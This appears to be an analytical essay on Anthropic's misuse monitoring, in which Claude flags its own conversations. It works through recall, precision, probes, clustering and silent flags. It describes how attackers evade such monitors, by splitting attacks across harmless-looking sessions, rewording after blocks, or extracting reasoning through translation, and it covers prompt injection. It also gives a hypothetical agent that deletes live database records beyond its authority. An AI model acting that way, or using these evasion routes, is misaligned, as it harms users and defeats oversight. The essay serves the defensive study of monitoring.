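Claude catches 62% of the less urgent harmful conversations if half of all harmful conversations are high-priority, but only 30% if three-quarters are. Missing a mild violation matters less than missing ransomware, but a serious operation can begin with requests that look mild.

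Claude's verdict is only a yes or a no, but the model computes a probability for each answer before it writes, and researchers can choose how high the probability of a yes must be to count as a flag. Anthropic probably set this threshold so that Claude flagged 1% of the harmless conversations, then measured recall, since it would have needed some such adjustment to compare several models at the same false-positive rate. In daily use Claude may simply write the likelier answer, in which case its recall and false-positive rate would differ somewhat from the published figures.

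Claude writes a report after every response, so it also matters whether the 1% refers to conversations or to reports. If a harmless conversation had 20 reports, each with an independent 1% chance of being a false alarm, 18% of such conversations would get at least one false alarm. The real figure would be lower, because successive reports cover nearly the same text and tend to agree. Zhang and colleagues give recall as a share of conversations, so their false-positive rate probably refers to conversations too.

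### Agreement with a stronger classifier

Real traffic is unlabeled. People could label a sample by hand, but if one conversation in 200 is harmful, they would have to read about 200,000 to find 1,000 harmful ones. A prompted classifier can label the sample instead, but the test then measures agreement with the classifier, so Claude's recall on conversations that are actually harmful could be higher or lower than 78%.

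For example, the classifier might flag 6,000 conversations, of which 5,000 are harmful and 1,000 are false alarms. If Claude flags 4,680 of them, the published figure is 78%, regardless of how many of the 4,680 are harmful. If 4,500 are harmful and 180 are false alarms, Claude has caught 90% of the harmful conversations and avoided most of the classifier's mistakes. If 3,700 are harmful and 980 are false alarms, Claude has caught 74% of the harmful conversations and repeated nearly all the mistakes.

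Harmful conversations that both systems miss don't affect the test's result. With another 1,000 of them, Claude's true recall in the more favourable case would be 75% instead of 90%, but the test would still show 78%.

Claude's reports and the labels used to test them may share the same mistakes. Claude's teacher, Claude Mythos Preview, was a kind of prompted classifier. If Anthropic used the same model or a closely related one to label the test conversations, the test mostly measures how well Claude learned its teacher's judgement. AI寒武纪 lists the teacher's blind spots among the method's weaknesses, and a test with such labels would not reveal them.

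Claude may also be right where the classifier is wrong, and the test then counts a correct flag as a false positive. A different detector provides some evidence of this. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe that Reflection AI built to find cyber misuse in long sessions with AI agents. A language model had divided each session into chunks and labelled them. The probe flagged 0.8% of the chunks in entirely harmless sessions, but 21% of the supposedly harmless chunks in sessions that also contained harm. When the researchers read some of the flagged chunks from the harmful sessions, many appeared to be harmful after all, so part of the probe's apparent error came from wrong labels. Such labelling mistakes are probably rarer in conversations that a classifier has judged harmless as a whole than in sessions known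 to contain harm.

### From rates to conversations

If a hypothetical 0.5% of conversations were harmful, one million conversations would include 5,000 harmful ones and 995,000 harmless ones. Claude would catch 3,900 of the harmful conversations and wrongly flag 9,950 harmless ones. Its precision would be 3,900 out of 13,850, or 28%.

The table shows the same calculation for other shares, with recall fixed at 78% and the false-positive rate at 1%.

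| Share of conversations that are harmful | Harmful conversations per million | Caught | Harmless conversations flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50,000 | 39,000 | 9,500 | 80% |
| 1% | 10,000 | 7,800 | 9,900 | 44% |
| 0.5% | 5,000 | 3,900 | 9,950 | 28% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 780 | 9,990 | 7% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 78 | 9,999 | 0.8% |

The number of false alarms hardly changes from row to row, because nearly all conversations are harmless in every row. Frank Brown, one of the commenters 新智元 quotes, said of the published figures that 1% of so many ordinary chats is still a lot of innocent users.

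A flag multiplies the odds that a conversation is harmful by 78, the ratio of recall to the false-positive rate. If 0.5% of conversations are harmful, the odds are 1 to 199 before a flag and 78 to 199 after it. A flag is more likely to be right than wrong only if more than about 1.3% of all conversations are harmful.

A precision of 28% is useful in a first filter, though far too low for banning people automatically. A slower and more careful reviewer could read all 13,850 flagged conversations, which are 1.4% of the million, and would find harm in more than one in four of them, compared with one in 200 across the full million.

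Counting harm that the reference classifier missed would raise these precision figures, but only slightly unless it missed a great deal. If the classifier found 4,500 of the 5,000 harmful conversations, 3,510 of Claude's flags would count as correct and 9,955 as false. Even if all 500 missed conversations were among the flags counted as false, precision would rise only from 26% to 30%.

Changes in the false-positive rate matter much more, and a rate measured on one kind of traffic may not hold on another. Alfano and colleagues set their probe's threshold to flag 1% of harmless sessions in a deliberately hard validation set. The probe then flagged 0.09% of harmless sessions in a separate collection of ordinary coding work and 3.6% of those from one data vendor. If Claude's false-positive rate varied over the same range while its recall stayed at 78%, its precision in the example would range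 from 81% down to 10%.

Precision is probably higher for high-priority flags than for flags in general, because a harmless conversation that Claude mistakes for a violation will often look like a mild violation. Calculating it would require knowing how often Claude gives a harmless conversation a score of 7 or more. The 1% figure includes false flags of every score, so combining it with the 94% would probably understate the precision of high-priority flags.

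### Four model sizes

The main evidence that self-assessment improves with model size is an experiment with four models, which 新智元 lists as extra small, small, medium and large. At a false-positive rate of 1%, their recall was about 16%, 44%, 53% and 96%, respectively.

The largest model scored 96%, well above the 78% for Fable 5. 新智元 and AI寒武纪 both report the size experiment, but neither explains the gap or identifies the conversations Anthropic tested the models on. Anthropic's range has four tiers (Haiku, Sonnet, Opus and Fable), so the largest model might be Fable 5, but the size labels don't establish that.

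The most likely explanation is that the test set was easier. 新智元 reports that Anthropic generated more than a thousand pairs of training examples, each with a real violation and a harmless request that resembles it. In one pair, the violation is a request to scan the servers on a hospital's internal network, and the harmless request is from a student revising for an exam who asks how vulnerabilities work. Some examples were in other languages or disguised with garbled text. If Anthropic kept some of these pairs for the size experiment, the models were tested on the same kind of material they had trained on, with clear right answers. Real conversations are messier, and their labels are less reliable. The test may also have contained mostly serious violations. Fable 5's recall on high-priority traffic was 94%, which is close to 96%.

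Results from Reflection AI's probe show that the test data alone can change a detection rate by nearly 20 points. At the same 1% setting, the probe caught 92.1% of harmful sessions that the company had generated with an automated attacker, but only 72.7% of those from deployment data. It also raised more false alarms on the deployment data (1.3% of harmless sessions, against 0.2%), so the gap would have been wider at equal false-positive rates. These results don't reveal which conversations Anthropic used.

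The order of the four results is fairly good evidence that larger models do better. If size had no effect, the four models would rank in order of size by chance only once in 24 times. The amount of improvement from one model to the next is harder to interpret, partly because recall at a fixed false-positive rate doesn't rise in proportion to a model's ability.

To see why, imagine that each model gives every conversation a suspicion score. The scores of harmless conversations follow a bell curve, and those of harmful ones follow the same curve, shifted upwards by *d* standard deviations. A false-positive rate of 1% puts the cut-off 2.33 standard deviations above the harmless average, so

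recall = Φ(*d* − 2.33)

where Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *z*. A model with a *d* of 1.33 has a recall of 16%, like Anthropic's smallest. The table compares the actual results with those of an imaginary series in which each larger model adds exactly one standard deviation.

| Model | Recall in Anthropic's experiment | Recall with equal steps in *d* |
|---|---|---|
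| Extra small | 16% | 16% |
| Small | 44% | 50% |
| Medium | 53% | 84% |
| Large | 96% | 98% |

In the hypothetical series, ability rises steadily, but recall rises by 34 points twice and then by 14. A jump in recall therefore doesn't have to mean a jump in ability. Still, the actual results are uneven even when measured by *d*, with values of about 1.3, 2.2, 2.4 and 4.1. The medium model is barely better than the small one, and the large model is far ahead of both.

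The uneven growth has several possible explanations. The labels don't include each model's parameter count or training compute, so the medium model may be close in size to the small one. The largest may also be newer and better trained, as well as having more parameters. Some of the unevenness may be noise. A difference between 44% and 53% could easily be chance if the test had only 100 harmful conversations, but would be unlikely to be if it had 1,000. The cut-off also adds noise because it depends on the few harmless conversations that look most suspicious, such as the ten highest-scoring in a set of 1,000.

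Four data points without a numerical scale can't support a forecast. A model larger than any tested could raise the score on this test by at most four points. Its score might even fall if it judged better than the classifier that produced the labels, because every disagreement with the classifier counts as an error, even when the model is right.

The experiment also doesn't show whether detection improves fast enough, since the conversations of better models are probably harder to judge. If all four models assessed the same conversations, the experiment shows that larger models judge a given conversation better. To find out whether self-assessment keeps up as conversations get harder, Anthropic would have to repeat the Fable 5 measurement on each new model's own traffic, with labels from a classifier that had also improved.

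### What other researchers have found

The idea that stronger general models make better detectors predates self-assessment. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection*, a 2025 blog post, reported that general language models detected misuse better than specialised filters, even with a basic prompt. Its title refers to a maxim in AI research that general methods with more computation eventually beat specialised ones designed by hand. The post argued that detecting misuse is a capability like any other, so developers could use more powerful models to catch subtle cases.

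The study also found that leading models lacked what it called metacognitive coherence, meaning that a model might recognise a request as harmful when asked and yet fulfil it. Self-assessment makes use of this gap when Claude reports ransomware it has just written. The models in the study are long out of date, and the researchers noted that they had no access to the leading companies' monitoring systems.

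In Reflection AI's study from November 2026, however, a very small specialised detector beat general models in the main test. The detector is a probe with about 350,000 parameters. It reads the activations of Beam, the company's own language model, at every token and updates a running memory, so that each score reflects what came before. Alfano and colleagues trained it on more than a million labelled chunks and tested it on 6,282 other sessions with a median length of about 19,000 tokens. They compared it with three general language models, including Kimi K3, which read one chunk at a time along with the preceding text and scored the chunk for harmfulness.

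| Detector | Harmful chunks caught, 1% setting | Harmful chunks caught, 5% setting | Harmful sessions caught, 1% setting | Harmful sessions caught, 5% setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflection AI's probe | 65.0% | 93.1% | 80.2% | 94.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 27.7% | 72.7% | 64.9% | 92.6% |

Each setting is the share of harmless validation sessions that a detector may flag. The probe's advantage is largest in locating the harm within a session. It nearly disappears when the detector has to decide whether a session contains any harm and is allowed more false alarms. All detectors did worse deep into long sessions, although differences in content may explain part of the decline. Self-assessment may also do worse late in the long coding sessions that Anthropic most wants to monitor, and an average over all traffic wouldn't show this.

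The general models did better on single requests. In a test with 1,000 harmful cybersecurity requests and 750 harmless ones, all three outperformed the probe at low false-positive rates.

These results don't refute the 2025 argument. The general models in Reflection AI's test had only a prompt and one attempt at each chunk, while the probe was trained on a million examples of how to apply the policy. Those examples came from a language model that worked through a series of policy questions for each chunk, so the probe was imitating a slower and more careful general model. Claude's training for self-assessment follows a similar pattern, except that the model being trained is also a large language model. Alfano and colleagues also found that the probe kept improving as they added training data, with no clear plateau at a million chunks, so increasing model size is not the only way to make a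 detector more accurate.

The probe's 80.2% of sessions at the 1% setting and Claude's 78% of conversations can't be used to rank the two methods. The probe targets only cyber misuse, whereas self-assessment covers every kind of harm. Alfano and colleagues also excluded chunks their labeller couldn't clearly classify, which removed some of the hardest cases. Their validation set was deliberately difficult, so a 1% limit on its harmless sessions is probably stricter than a 1% limit on ordinary traffic.

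Harmful sessions made up 45% of Reflection AI's test set, which doesn't affect recall but makes the flags look very reliable. At the 1% setting, the probe flagged about 2,270 harmful sessions and 34 harmless ones, a precision of over 98%. If only 0.5% of traffic were harmful, the same recall and false-positive rate would give a precision of 29%, about the same as Claude's in the earlier example.

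A direct comparison would require training a similar probe on Fable 5's activations to detect the same kinds of harm, then running both detectors on the same conversations at the same false-positive rate. Outside researchers can't do this because they don't have access to Claude's activations or traffic.

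## Detecting harms that Claude was not trained to report

Reflection AI trained its probe on examples of cyber misuse, so the probe probably won't react to a romance scam. Any detector with fixed labels has this limitation. When a new harm appears, someone has to notice it, write a rule, collect examples and retrain the detector, which may miss the harm completely until then. Zhang and colleagues say self-assessment helps them identify emergent harms, meaning kinds of misuse that existing rules and detectors don't cover.

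Misuse can involve a new method or a new kind of harm. The Russian-speaking espionage actor in Anthropic's September report broke into at least three companies that run guest Wi-Fi for hotels and redirected guests' traffic to its own servers. This is an unusual way to reach a Ukrainian official, but a detector for cyberattacks has a fair chance of recognising it because it is still a cyberattack. Distillation, in which someone harvests Claude's outputs to train another model, is a newer kind of harm. That person may ask only ordinary programming and mathematics questions, and a detector that looks for dangerous subjects would find nothing.

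### Leaving a category out of the training data

Anthropic tested whether self-assessment works on harms missing from its training data. According to AI寒武纪, the researchers deleted the examples of either cyberattacks or financial fraud, then measured Claude's recall on that kind of harm. Recall hardly fell, and for fraud it stayed at 80% to more than 90%. The article doesn't explain the range, which might cover several models or settings.

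AI寒武纪 contrasts this with probes, which it says can recognise only preset labels, but it gives no result for a probe in the same test. The comparison matters because a probe can also carry over to new harms to some extent. A simple probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results:

score = *w* · *h*

Here *h* is the list of activations and *w* is the list of weights. Training on cyberattacks points *w* in the direction in which cyberattack conversations differ from harmless ones. Suppose fraud conversations differ from harmless ones just as strongly, but in a direction at an angle *θ* to *w*. If the probe separates cyberattacks from harmless conversations by *d* standard deviations, it separates fraud from harmless ones by only *d* cos *θ*. The table applies the bell-curve formula for recall at a 1% false-positive rate, with *d* = 4.

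| Overlap between fraud and cyberattacks (cos *θ*) | Separation for fraud | Recall on fraud |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 95% |
| 0.8 | 3.2 | 81% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 37% |
| 0 | 0 | 1% |

With no overlap, the probe flags fraud no more often than it flags harmless conversations. With an overlap of 0.8, it catches 81% of fraud despite being given no examples of fraud, and that rate is at the low end of Claude's range. Anthropic's experiment is good evidence that self-assessment generalises, but showing that it generalises better than a probe would require running a probe on the same test.

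### How general Claude's understanding is

AI寒武纪 concludes that Claude uses its general intelligence to understand malice rather than memorising forbidden words. The evidence supports the claim about memorisation well, since a model that had only learned which words go with a flag would not have learned any words related to fraud.

The claim about malice goes further than the evidence. Claude already knew about fraud before this training. Its pretraining data must include many news stories, court records and warnings about scams, and Anthropic separately trains it to decline requests for fraudulent content. The researchers removed fraud only from the training on reports, so Claude just had to work out that the reporting task applied to fraud too. That is much easier than recognising a harm nobody has written about.

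The remaining examples probably helped as well. Phishing is a type of fraud and also a common first step in a cyberattack, so deleting one of those categories leaves related examples in the other. Deleting both at once would be a harder test.

It would also help to know how well a Claude model performs with the same instruction but no training in self-assessment. Phute and colleagues and *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* reported good results from general models with only a prompt. If that Claude model caught 80% of fraud, most of Anthropic's result would come from what the model already knew, and training on other harms would have added little.

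Recall also doesn't count false positives. Anthropic generated its training violations together with harmless requests that resemble them. If the researchers deleted the harmless requests paired with fraud along with the fraud violations, Claude had no examples of innocent questions about, say, bank transfers, and it could have kept its recall high by flagging most questions on the subject. This would barely change the overall false-positive rate. Suppose 2% of harmless conversations are about payments, and Claude's false-positive rate on those rises from 1% to 20%. The overall rate rises only from 1% to 1.38%, although people who ask about payments face 20 times as many false alarms.

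### What Claude flagged in real use

新智元 reports that Anthropic's existing rules did not cover about a third of the flags from the first four months. The article doesn't specify whether Anthropic counted every flag, only the high-priority ones, or a sample that staff had examined. The figure is a share of flags, so it doesn't mean that a third of all misuse is new.

If Anthropic counted every flag, many of the flags in that third are probably false alarms. In the earlier example, where 0.5% of conversations are harmful, Claude flags 13,850 conversations per million, and a third of them is about 4,600. Only 3,900 of all the flags are correct, so at least 700 of the 4,600 would be mistakes, even if all the correct flags were in that third. Strange but harmless conversations are also the least likely to fit a category. If staff had instead checked the flags and discarded the mistakes, a third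 would be a remarkable share.

The accuracy test may also have undercounted such finds. If the classifier that supplied the labels applied Anthropic's written policies, it was unlikely to label harms they don't cover, so some of the 1% of apparent false positives may be emergent harm.

The known examples are attempts to extract Claude's reasoning, prompt injection, and AI agents that exceeded their authority. People who want to copy a model value the reasoning it writes before an answer more than the answer itself. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (2026), an article on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, describes a test by Anthropic in which a model trained on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks, while one trained on summaries scored 71.8%. People trying to copy Claude therefore look for ways to get the full reasoning, for example by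 asking Claude to translate its earlier reasoning into another language, a request that looks harmless.

Anthropic already knew about reasoning extraction, though, and Fable 5 had a distillation classifier at launch. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) describes industrial-scale campaigns that often use networks of fraudulent accounts, and gives early evidence that new countermeasures have cut the amount of data that distillers harvest by around 90 to 99%. A flag outside the categories Claude reports can therefore still concern a harm that Anthropic was already fighting.

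In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material Claude will read, such as a web page or an email, hoping Claude will follow them as if they came from the user. The user may well be the victim, so a reviewer has to work out who put the harmful text there.

According to 新智元, Claude several times exceeded its authority while working as an agent and then flagged this in its own report. An agent told to clear out a test database might, for instance, find the password to the live one and delete records there too. These cases aren't misuse, because no person was trying to cause harm. Claude's report is supposed to cover harmful requests, and nobody made one, so if Claude had read its instructions literally, it would have called the conversations harmless. These flags are arguably better evidence that Claude has a general sense of harm than the fraud experiment is, because the training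 examples probably contained few cases like them.

Still, these are only the cases that Claude flagged. Nobody has a labelled collection of unknown harms, so nobody can calculate Claude's recall on them. Claude could be catching most emergent harm or very little of it.

### Finding patterns in the flags

A reviewer can learn little from one odd flag, but 200 similar ones may be part of a campaign. 凤凰网 says that Anthropic clusters the flags that fit no existing category. A clustering program usually converts each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers, and then groups the texts whose numbers are close. The one-sentence explanations in Claude's reports would suit this method, although the article doesn't specify what Anthropic clusters.

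Anthropic had used clustering before to look for patterns nobody had thought to search for. *Clio* (2024), short for "Claude insights and observations", introduced a system that finds common uses of Claude across millions of conversations without people having to read them, much as Google Trends does for web searches. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a study of Clio's privacy protections, explains that a model first records a feature of each chat, such as the user's request, and leaves out personal details. The system then groups similar chats and removes groups with too few chats (fewer than 50, for example) or too few users. Finally, a model grades the summary of each remaining group from 1 to 5 for how well it protects privacy.

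Clio sorts conversations of every kind, whereas the newer method sorts only those that Claude has flagged, which makes rare misuse much easier to see. Suppose that 60 conversations in a million involve a new scam. They make up 0.006% of what Clio sorts and could easily be lost in a large group about customer messages. If Claude flags 40 of them, and a third of its 13,850 flags fit no category, the scam makes up nearly 0.9% of the uncategorized flags being clustered, about 140 times its share of all conversations. A minimum group size of 50 would still hide these 40 flags, so a search for misuse needs a lower minimum than a study of ordinary use.

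But Clio can reveal a pattern across conversations that each look harmless, like the thousands of political posts from a single account. Clustering Claude's flags won't reveal that pattern if Claude flags none of the conversations.

### Improving the other detectors

Anthropic also compares Claude's reports with the results of its probes and cybersecurity classifiers to find conversations that only Claude flagged, 凤凰网 writes. Some of these involve familiar harms. The largest case AI寒武纪 mentions is more than 100,000 violations involving child abuse by a single API customer, and Anthropic's policy already covered child safety. 新智元 adds that more than half of the offending organisations found through self-assessment had triggered no other safeguard in the previous month. Judging how well the detectors complement each other would also require knowing the share of offenders that other safeguards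 caught and Claude missed.

Zhang and colleagues say that self-assessment has helped them improve their other classifiers, and these disagreements are probably the reason. When two detectors that cover the same harm disagree, one of them must be wrong, so developers learn more from a disagreement than from a conversation picked at random. A slower classifier or a person can decide which detector was right. If Claude was right to flag the conversation, developers can add it to the other detector's training data as an example of harm; if not, they can use it as a harmless example in Claude's next round of training.

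Once reviewers understand a cluster of conversations that shows an emergent harm and have written a rule for it, Anthropic can train a probe or a classifier on those conversations. Unlike self-assessment, the new detector can stop a response. But a cluster of 40 conversations is a small training set. Reflection AI's probe was still improving at a million labelled chunks, so the developers would probably have to generate many more examples.

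Claude's flags on reasoning extraction may have helped Anthropic build its current distillation classifier, though this is a guess. According to 华尔街见闻, the classifier has two stages and a false-positive rate below 0.1%, and it has blocked attempts to have Claude translate its reasoning or write it inside particular tags.

### Exempting authorised security research

A detector with a broad definition of harm will also flag legitimate work that resembles an attack, such as security researchers breaking into software to fix it. Anthropic's real-time classifiers deliberately block some of this work. According to its account of Fable's safeguards, Anthropic blocks a "safety margin" of harmless and low-risk requests out of caution, and it made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for other models.

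Anthropic can use the hidden instruction to exempt research on a named target, and Claude still flags attacks on other targets. AI寒武纪 calls the accuracy excellent but gives no figure.

The exemption affects only the report. The system adds it after Claude has responded, so a real-time classifier that blocks the researcher's request will still block it.

Exempting one target is safer than exempting a trusted customer altogether. In the ShinyHunters case, the attackers used a stolen API key to attack a French retail chain and other targets. If the key's owner had been a security company with a blanket exemption, Claude would have flagged none of these attacks. If the exemption had covered only a single program, Claude could still have flagged the attack on the retailer.

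It matters who can grant an exemption, because if customers could write their own, a criminal with an account could exempt himself. In Anthropic's ransomware example, the user also said that the work was part of a security exercise, and Claude was right not to take that as permission. AI寒武纪 writes that an administrator adds the exemption, but doesn't specify whether the administrator works for Anthropic or for the customer.

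The scope is also hard to define when the target is open-source software. An exploit that works on a researcher's own copy may work on every unpatched server running the same program, so an exemption that names only the program could cover an attack on a hospital as well as a test machine. If the exemption also named the permitted machines or networks, Claude could tell the two apart, at least when the target's address appears in the session.

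## What happens to a flag

When Claude flags a conversation, the user notices nothing, and the flag is stored until night. AI寒武纪 writes that a system then groups the day's flags by organisation and refers any account with several high-priority flags in one day to the safety team. According to 新智元, the people who enforce Anthropic's rules receive the results as a list arranged by organisation.

Everything up to that list is automatic, as is the check that 凤凰网 describes, in which a prompted classifier rereads flagged conversations with the full policies. People then read the conversations, decide whether someone broke the rules, and choose how to respond. 新智元 describes the list as going to a human team first, although it also blames the system for accounts that developers found closed when they woke up, which sounds like an automatic ban.

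According to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026), the company introduced 30-day retention with Fable 5 because the most sophisticated misuse can extend over many sessions and accounts. A system that discarded each interaction right after checking it would miss connections between conversations.

### Why several flags mean more than one

A single flag is weak evidence, because most flags may be mistakes if misuse is rare. Several flags on the same account are much stronger evidence. Suppose 100,000 accounts each have 20 conversations in a day, and 100 of those accounts belong to people who misuse Claude in five of their conversations. Claude flags 78% of harmful conversations and 1% of harmless ones, and each verdict is independent of the others.

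| Rule for getting on the list | Harmful accounts listed | Harmless accounts listed | Share of the list that is harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one flag | 100 | 18,200 | 0.5% |
| At least three flags | 93 | 100 | 48% |

The stricter rule drops seven of the harmful accounts and more than 99% of the harmless ones. Real lists would keep more of the harmless accounts, because mistakes are not independent. For example, someone who tests software for security flaws all day could get several false flags in one morning.

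A company with 10,000 harmless conversations a day would also get about 100 false flags, so ranking organisations by number of flags would put Anthropic's largest customers at the top every night. Counting only high-priority flags helps, since Claude probably gives low scores to most of the harmless conversations it flags. Anthropic could also compare an organisation's flags with its total number of conversations, but then a few criminals inside a large company would be harder to see.

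### What people decide

Anthropic says that people who review flags still add value by confirming real misuse and clearing false positives. Reviewers also have to work out who is responsible. If attackers are using a stolen key, the organisation at the top of the list is the victim. Banning it would stop the attack but also cut off an innocent company, when cancelling the key might be enough.

If the reviewer confirms a violation, Anthropic can warn the user or ban the account. In the cases in its September threat report, Anthropic also used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards, and shared intelligence with authorities and other companies where appropriate. It occasionally goes to the police. *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a case from August 2026, when the company went to the police over a user's threats against its staff.

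### Why Anthropic doesn't block on a flag

Claude can give a conversation a priority of 10 before the user sends the next message, so Anthropic could use the report to stop the conversation there. Anthropic tried this on 24 test tasks. AI寒武纪 and 新智元 both report that blocking lowered the attackers' success rate only from 79% to 54%, which corresponds to a drop from 19 tasks to 13. 新智元 adds that Claude flagged 21 of the 24 attempts when the reports stayed hidden.

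Both articles give the same explanation. An attacker who sees a request blocked knows which one to reword and can keep trying until something works. A hidden flag gives the attacker no reason to change anything.

Repeated attempts therefore help the attacker in one case and the reviewer in the other. If a detector catches each attempt with probability *r*, independently of the rest, then after *k* attempts

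chance that at least one gets past a block = 1 − *r*ᵏ

chance that Claude has flagged none of them = (1 − *r*)ᵏ

With *r* = 0.78, Claude's recall on Fable 5 traffic, the chances are:

| Attempts | At least one gets past a block | No attempt flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22% | 22% |
| 3 | 53% | 1% |
| 5 | 71% | 0.05% |
| 10 | 92% | less than 0.0001% |

The assumption that verdicts are independent is again too simple. A detector tends to give similar verdicts on similar requests, so random rewording would achieve less than the table suggests. But an attacker who can see which requests are blocked would use that information to choose the next wording.

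The test had only 24 tasks, so the measured success rate of 54% is compatible with a true rate from about a third to three-quarters. That rate is also a different measure from the 21 out of 24 attempts Claude flagged, since a flag records an attempt without preventing it. If attackers succeed at 19 tasks when nothing blocks them, silent review lets through six more harmful results than blocking does. Claude missed only three attempts, so it would have flagged at least 16 of the 19 successes.

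If Anthropic blocked flagged attempts, they would stay on record, and a reviewer could still find the account. The greater loss would be that attackers could use the blocks to find wording that Claude doesn't flag, then use it from the start on a new account. That wording would also get past the nightly review. Keeping the reports hidden makes it harder for attackers to learn how to avoid them.

False positives are another reason for caution. At the published setting, Claude would interrupt one harmless conversation in 100. Anthropic's best blocking classifier refused one harmless query in 2,000 on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Conversations and queries are different units, but the gap is large.

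Anthropic relies on Claude's refusals and real-time classifiers to block misuse, and treats offline monitoring as an added layer. Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers are supposed to block every request to develop malware, so most such requests should fail before anyone needs to review them. But those classifiers aren't meant to cover fraud and scams that don't involve a technical attack. The nightly review deals with whatever got past the earlier layers or was outside their scope.

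Claude has already delivered the harmful response by the time Anthropic acts on a flag. A flag that arrives just after the nightly grouping takes almost a day to reach a list, and then a person still has to review it. How much the delay matters depends on the harm. The attackers who used a stolen API key for about three weeks would have lost about nine-tenths of that time if Anthropic had stopped them on the second day. If someone needs only one answer, such as a missing step in making a weapon, a ban the next morning comes too late. A ban also can't recover a script that the user has already saved.

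### What the reviews have found

In the largest known case, an API customer (a business or developer whose own software sends requests to Claude) had more than 100,000 violations involving child abuse. According to AI寒武纪, Anthropic submitted the evidence to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the US clearing house for reports of child sexual exploitation.

The number is hard to interpret. Claude writes a report after every response, so one long conversation could account for many violations. An API customer may also run an app with thousands of users, in which case the requests could have come from many people, and the customer's fault may have been failing to control them.

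It is also odd that the count got so high. Even spread over the four months from June to September, 100,000 violations would be more than 800 a day, which should put an account on the nightly list immediately. Perhaps the customer sent most of the requests within a few days, the investigators counted older conversations after finding the account, or the review was slow.

Self-assessment runs only on Fable 5 and later models, so this was large-scale misuse of a recent model. Anthropic's September threat report covers seven areas, and child abuse is not one of them. Fable's near absence from that report is therefore even weaker evidence that its safeguards work.

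In the other case, from September, a group was using Claude Code to write scripts that automated romance-investment scams, in which a scammer courts someone online for weeks and then persuades them to put money into a fake investment. Most of the programming would look like ordinary work on a messaging or customer-service system. Claude had to connect the code with its purpose, which may appear only briefly in a long coding session, for instance in a message template. The scam depends on reaching many people and takes weeks to complete, so banning the group after its first scripts could still protect many of the people it had contacted.

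Zhang and colleagues write that self-assessment has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods did not identify. 新智元 reports that more than half of the organisations found this way had triggered no other safeguard in the previous month. That figure would be more informative with the total number of organisations, since half of ten is a much smaller achievement than half of a thousand.

The way the system works may also push the share up. If another safeguard catches an organisation quickly and Anthropic bans it, it never collects enough flags to reach the nightly list, so the list disproportionately contains organisations that the other safeguards missed. The remaining organisations, just under half, had set off another safeguard within the month and were still active. For them, self-assessment may have helped mainly by moving them up the queue.

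### When every session looks harmless

Grouping adds up Claude's verdicts, so it can't find an operation unless Claude flags some of the conversations. An attacker can avoid flags by dividing the work into tasks that each look innocent. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) cites an operation, described in Anthropic's September report, that targeted about 50 organisations. One AI agent gave tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next, so no single session had to contain the whole attack.

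Anthropic turned to hierarchical summarisation for this problem when it released computer use in October 2024. A request to click a button on a website might come from someone testing the site or from a click farm, which defrauds advertisers with fake clicks. The difference is visible only in the overall pattern of requests. Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues described Anthropic's solution in *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* in February 2025.

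Each summary reduces an interaction of up to hundreds of thousands of tokens to a few hundred tokens, so hundreds of summaries fit into one prompt. The model uses them to write a report on the user that assigns a level of harm and cites typical interactions as evidence. A human reviewer reads the report and, if it looks serious, checks the cited interactions and a random sample of the user's other interactions. The reviewer checks the random sample because the model might have cited only interactions that support its conclusion.

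Staff compared the first-stage summaries with the original interactions and judged 96% of them accurate enough to determine harm, and 98% complete enough. Sumers and colleagues had no equally direct test for the second stage, where the model infers a pattern, but they found that the system detected harms missing from its instructions, such as attempts to buy materials for explosives. At that time, the worst misuse it found outside Anthropic's own tests was advertising spam.

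The summaries describe harmless-looking interactions too, so the second stage can find a pattern among them. Self-assessment discards this information because Claude reports only a negative verdict on a conversation it considers harmless, and even a thousand such verdicts can't reveal a pattern. But summarising every interaction requires a model to read them all again, which is the extra processing that self-assessment was meant to avoid.

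Isak and Dressman (2026), in *Magnet*, measured how much a detector misses when it judges sessions separately. In their August study, they chose two harmful goals, one involving phishing and the other an improvised weapon, and had experts divide each into smaller tasks. They gave the tasks to nine models in three ways, with 20 runs for each combination of goal, model and method, or 1,080 runs. They counted an attempt as successful if the combined results met at least half the items on a checklist.

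When the models got all the tasks in one prompt, 18.7% of attempts succeeded. The rate rose to 26% when the tasks came one after another in the same conversation, and to 37.4% when each went to a new session. Refusals became rarer at each step, which suggests that the models recognised the goal less often as they saw less of it. Dividing the work made little difference for GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, however.

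Isak and Dressman then compared three detectors on 336 scenarios. The harmless scenarios included ordinary ChatGPT conversations and failed attacks. One detector judged each session alone. Another, the compression detector, picked out the 20 most suspicious messages from all of a user's sessions and judged them together.

The third was their own system, Magnet, which keeps a list of what the user has obtained. Experts first write down the parts that each kind of attack requires. A model then reads Claude's or another assistant's answers in a session, ignoring what the user claimed to want, and marks each part as present or absent. With *v*ⱼ for the marks from session *j*, the user's total is

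*V* = *v*₁ OR *v*₂ OR … OR *v*ₙ

so a part counts as present if it appeared in any session. If an attack needs four parts, and a user gets one on Monday, the same one again on Tuesday and two others on Friday, the total is three out of four. Magnet flags the user once the total reaches a chosen fraction. Harmless sessions in between don't reduce it.

| Detector | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
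| Each session alone | 96.2% | 44.6% |
| The 20 most suspicious messages | 94.5% | 72.0% |
| Magnet | about 95% | 75.0% |

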